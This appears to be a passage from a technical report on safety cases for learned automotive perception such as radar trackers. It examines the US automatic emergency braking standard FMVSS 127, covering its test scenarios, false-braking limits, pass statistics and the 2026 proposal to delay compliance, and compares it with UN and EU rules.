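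*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that international rules also require a safety argument for the type approval of automated vehicles, and proposes building it during design. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) stresses that the argument has to show how each document contributes to safety, not just collect them. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) applies two newer standards to cars at higher levels of automation. SMIRK leaves unfamiliar objects to the driver, which may not be possible in such cars. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) accordingly treats detecting unfamiliar inputs as a crucial part of assurance at higher levels of autonomy.

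Researchers are also moving on to larger networks. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) covers models that combine vision, language and driving actions. It lists SMIRK among earlier learned components, along with trajectory prediction in Baidu's open-source Apollo driving system.

Apparently no one has published a safety case for a learned radar tracker. The closest work is probably Jain's, which simulates AI-based radar perception under a rule-based supervisor and compares two designs. AMLAS could guide such a case, but SMIRK's evidence would be a poor template because its network processes one image at a time, whereas a tracker carries information from frame to frame. A tracker's safety case would need requirements for how long a track may disappear and how often it may jump to another object.

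## The US automatic braking rule: judging the whole car on a test track

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, requires automatic emergency braking on new passenger cars and light trucks of up to 4,536 kg. US regulators test for compliance by driving a finished car at a dummy and checking whether it stops in time. The standard applies equally to hand-written and learned software, and to cars with and without radar. A safety case for a learned tracker, by contrast, has to explain how the tracker works and why its remaining errors are tolerable.

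This approach follows from US law, under which a vehicle standard must be practicable, meet a safety need and use objective terms. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can then test them.

### What the car has to do

The current *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires the system to warn the driver and brake when a collision is imminent, at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. In track tests at the lower speeds in the standard's table, the car must not touch the target.

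| Scene | Speed of the tested car | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead | 10 to 80 km/h, or 70 to 100 km/h if the driver brakes too gently | Day |
| Car ahead driving at 20 km/h | 40 to 80 km/h, or 70 to 100 km/h if the driver brakes too gently | Day |
| Car 12 to 40 metres ahead starts to brake | 50 or 80 km/h | Day |
| Adult walks across from the right | 10 to 60 km/h | Day and night |
| Adult runs across from the left | 10 to 60 km/h | Day |
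| Child steps out from behind two parked cars | 10 to 50 km/h | Day |
| Adult stands in the lane | 10 to 55 km/h | Day and night |
| Adult walks along the lane, away from the car | 10 to 65 km/h | Day and night |

NHTSA may choose any speed in these ranges, so a carmaker has to be ready for all of them. The system must operate between 100 and 145 km/h, but no track test measures whether it stops the car in time at those speeds. Both fatal BlueCruise crashes happened at night and in this speed range.

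Several organisations asked for night tests with a vehicle ahead. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, which introduced the rule, NHTSA replied that it lacked data to show a need for them. It also expected radar to perform the same in any light. Radar does, but systems like Ford's also rely on a camera, which does not. According to NHTSA, 43% of fatal rear-end crashes by light vehicles in 2019 happened in the dark.

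The test in which a child walks out from between parked cars is probably the hardest for a radar. The side of the parked cars is at least 2.2 metres from the middle of the tested car's path, so a child walking at 5 km/h gets there about 1.6 seconds after emerging. A car at 50 km/h covers 22 metres in that time and needs about 11 metres to stop when braking at 0.9 g. That leaves roughly 0.8 seconds to detect the child, confirm the track and build up brake pressure. A tracker running at ten frames per second gets about eight frames in that time, with almost no difference in radial speed to distinguish the child from the parked cars.

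### Two tests for false braking

In one test, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. The car fails either test if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to any braking by the driver.

The gap between parked cars is a mild test of a radar's angular resolution. With a resolution of 5 degrees, the two echoes can merge into one in the middle of the car's path until the car is about 51 metres away. But a car at 80 km/h needs only about 28 metres to stop at 0.9 g, so the software can wait a second after the echoes separate before it has to decide whether to brake. Only a system that brakes early or is slow to drop a false track should fail.

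The limit of 0.25 g, or about 2.5 metres per second squared, allows some false braking. A car that loses 10 mph in three seconds, as in the mildest of the Tesla reports, slows at about 1.5 metres per second squared and could pass. Consumer Reports asked for a limit of zero. NHTSA answered that small decelerations are hard to distinguish from the effects of wind and tyre friction and are unlikely to cause a crash.

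NHTSA calls the two false-braking tests "by no means comprehensive" and leaves other situations to carmakers, who have commercial reasons to avoid false braking and may face a recall if it is excessive. Suppliers' and carmakers' groups wanted to drop both tests. One group, ASC, argued that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any specific false-braking test. This argument is stronger for a trained network, because a developer can add thousands of recordings of steel plates to the training data without reducing false braking in tunnels.

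### How little crowding and clutter the track contains

The track rules exclude most of the conditions that make radar sensing difficult. The car drives a straight path on a dry surface, with no rain or fog and no bridges, signs or gantries overhead. Apart from the test objects, the eCFR allows no vehicle or stationary object within 7.4 metres of either side of the path, which leaves a clear corridor about four lanes wide.

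| Condition that troubles radar trackers | Closest test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Metal in the road surface | Steel plate | Manhole covers, rails, several plates in a row |
| Bridges and signs overhead | None | Everything, since the track has none |
| Neighbouring objects that merge | Gap between two parked cars | Two people side by side, or a person beside a lorry |
| Hidden road users | Child behind parked cars | Anyone hidden by moving traffic, and any hidden person at night |
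| Ghosts from walls and guardrails | None | Everything, since the track has no such surfaces |
| Matching detections to the right track in a group | None | Every test has a single pedestrian or a single car ahead |

These restrictions make results repeatable, and without them a carmaker could dispute any failure. NHTSA also adopted a newer procedure for measuring how strongly the test dummies reflect radar, partly because it reduces the error that multipath reflections cause in laboratory measurements. On a city street, the tracker has to handle those reflections.

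Other groups proposed harder scenes, including a railway crossing, a curved approach and a car revealed suddenly. Honda said false braking is likely on a left-hand bend with a car parked on the right. NHTSA replied that better software can work out the shape of the road, but did not add a test for this. In its response to carmakers' petitions, NHTSA (2024) accepted that a standard cannot efficiently test the variability of the real world.

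### What one clean run proves

A car has to avoid the target every time NHTSA tests it. The agency's consumer rating programme had required success in only five of seven runs, and many manufacturers wanted the rule to do the same. A car with a 10% chance of hitting the target on each run would pass a five-of-seven test 97% of the time and a single-run test 90% of the time, but would avoid the target in all seven runs only 48% of the time.

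The strictness of the rule therefore depends on how many runs NHTSA does, which the standard does not fix. One clean run rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 95%. But a carmaker that wants a 95% chance of passing all of 100 runs needs a failure rate below about 1 in 2,000. That is stricter than the one miss in 1,000 pedestrians allowed in the braking example for ISO 21448, although it applies only to the scenes on the track.

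NHTSA's evidence that carmakers could comply was weaker than this. It tested six cars from model year 2023, and one of them avoided the vehicle ahead at least once in every condition. The carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, objected that this car did not avoid contact on every run in the hardest condition. NHTSA's best car for pedestrians, a Toyota Corolla Hybrid, also failed to avoid contact on every run. At night, using low beams, with a dummy walking along the lane, it avoided contact in two runs and touched the dummy at about 5 km/h or less in three.

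The agency replied that no manufacturer had yet designed a car for these tests, and that carmakers build to whatever threshold they face. Results that NHTSA cites from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety support this. The share of cars that avoided a stationary target at 70 km/h in every run rose from 10% to 56% between model years 2023 and 2024. This increase is strong evidence that the rule is achievable, but it is also a reason to doubt that passing on the track predicts performance in untested scenes.

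### Documents and data that NHTSA chose not to require

NHTSA considered two ways to look further into the system instead of testing for false braking. Under one, carmakers would have kept records showing that they followed process standards such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Volkswagen and the supplier ZF liked this option. Fiat Chrysler argued that a safety standard should concern only a vehicle at a test site, and Mitsubishi argued that nobody can predict and document every false-braking scenario. Consumer Reports and the safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wanted such records in addition to tests.

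The other option was to make cars store data whenever automatic braking cut the speed by more than about 20 km/h. The NTSB supported this because investigators otherwise have trouble finding out what a system did. Volkswagen objected that judging whether braking was justified usually requires camera images, which most current cars cannot store.

NHTSA adopted neither, though it expects that applying process standards in good faith makes unreasonable risks less likely, and it can demand such documents in an investigation. As a result, the regulator gets evidence from inside the system mostly after something has gone wrong. Stored braking events would have been especially useful for crowded streets, since they would have come from conditions that track tests leave out.

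### The duty to warn the driver

The system must continuously check for malfunctions, including performance loss caused only by a blocked sensor. It must light a warning when it detects a malfunction or when it adjusts its performance so far that it would no longer pass the tests.

According to NHTSA, the system must warn the driver if it switches off because snow covers the sensor, but not if conditions make braking less effective and the system has changed nothing internally. The rule therefore does not require a warning when a radar tracker merges two pedestrians without detecting the error.

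The rule therefore rewards developers for detecting blocked sensors but not for detecting difficult scenes. Suppose one carmaker builds a tracker that recognises dense clutter and raises its braking threshold there, as a careful designer might. If the car could then no longer pass the tests, it has to light the warning, perhaps several times on one trip through a city. A competitor's car whose tracker stays overconfident in the same clutter doesn't have to light it.

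The warning is also a single lamp for the driver. NHTSA considers it enough for drivers to know whether the system works to the standard, and leaves the lamp's design to carmakers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had reported two cars that failed to warn their drivers, one with a radar knocked out of line in a crash and the other with a camera skewed after a windscreen replacement. Suppliers suggested testing the lamp by covering the radar or taping over the camera. In 2024 NHTSA rejected a petition to write a test procedure into the standard.

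### When the software changes after the test

The standard does not address software updates. US law forbids carmakers from knowingly disabling equipment that a safety standard requires, so an update must not break the braking system. However, carmakers do not have to repeat the track tests for each new version.

This matters more for a learned component than for ordinary code, because retraining changes every weight at once. A network retrained to find more cyclists may get slightly worse at detecting children beside parked cars, and nobody can see that by reading the changes. The track tests are a good check for this kind of regression. There are 24 set-ups, counting the variants for lighting, impact point and driver braking, and a carmaker could repeat them with every release or approximate them in simulation.

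However, the tests cannot detect whether performance in crowds has worsened, because no set-up includes a crowd. If an update doubled the number of pedestrians missed in groups, the car would still pass all 24.

### The proposal of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving carmakers two more years to comply with the rule, as announced in its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Major manufacturers would have to comply from 1 September 2031 instead of 2029, and small ones from 2032 instead of 2030. The 2029 date stays in force until the agency adopts a final rule.

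The agency's reason is that, in preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. In 2024, NHTSA had concluded from its tests of 2023 models that manufacturers were close to meeting the rule.

The proposal would also clarify the tolerances on test speeds and add procedures for checking that a system can detect a malfunction and alert the driver, reversing NHTSA's 2024 refusal. NHTSA is asking for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking, and will accept comments for 60 days after publication. Those data could improve the rule more than the extra time would. The two false-braking tests don't measure how often cars brake needlessly per mile, and without that figure nobody can tell how much false braking the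 no-contact requirement will cause.

Safety groups objected the same day. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, Cathy Chase (2026), president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, calls the delay unnecessary and points out that the industry already had over five years and that about 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking. She also finds it odd to delay the rule while the government speeds up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking. The National Consumers League (2026) also opposed the delay.

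The 90% figure is weaker support than it looks. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 carmakers in a voluntary agreement have now fitted automatic braking to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. That agreement covers low-speed braking, tested at up to 40 km/h, so it doesn't show that the cars can stop from 80 km/h. Chase's argument about the harm from waiting is stronger. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year, so a two-year delay would mean more than 700 lives lost, or fewer if many cars meet the standard early.

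The delay also follows a lawsuit challenging the rule, which carmakers filed in a federal appeals court in January 2025 (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, *Petition for Review*, 2025). *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, by the lawyers Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), describes how the lawsuit and a freeze by the Trump administration left carmakers unsure whether, when and in what form the rule would take effect.

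### How other rules divide the work

UN Regulation 152, which the European Union and many other countries apply to emergency braking in cars, is more lenient than the US rule about collisions. It permits a collision at reduced speed in the harder tests and lets a car repeat a failed run. However, its false-braking tests include a curved road and a turning manoeuvre. NHTSA agreed that these conditions are relevant but did not adopt them. The EU set earlier deadlines, and all new cars there have needed emergency braking for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026.

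The larger difference is that under the UN system, an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. For automated lane keeping, UN Regulation 157 requires track and road tests plus an audit in which the manufacturer must explain its safety concept and how it dealt with foreseeable hazards. That is closer to a safety case than the US method is. The United States may keep its own method even for driverless cars. A planned rule listed by the Office of Management and Budget would assess automated driving through objective, practicable and repeatable tests.

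Euro NCAP has no legal force but can change its tests faster than a regulator. Its 2026 ratings score crash avoidance as one of four stages, alongside safe driving, crash protection and post-crash safety. The crash avoidance tests include turning scenes, which Standard 127 lacks. A car can earn partial points, so a weak result in one scene lowers its score without barring it from sale. According to ASC's comments on the US rule, Euro NCAP had no test for false braking at the time, because cars could be programmed to pass it.

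The EU AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for training data, accuracy, logging and human oversight in high-risk systems, but most of these do not apply directly to cars. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's existing approval laws and obliges the European Commission to take the requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The Act therefore covers the crowded-street data used to train a supplier's radar tracker only to the extent that future vehicle rules adopt its requirements.
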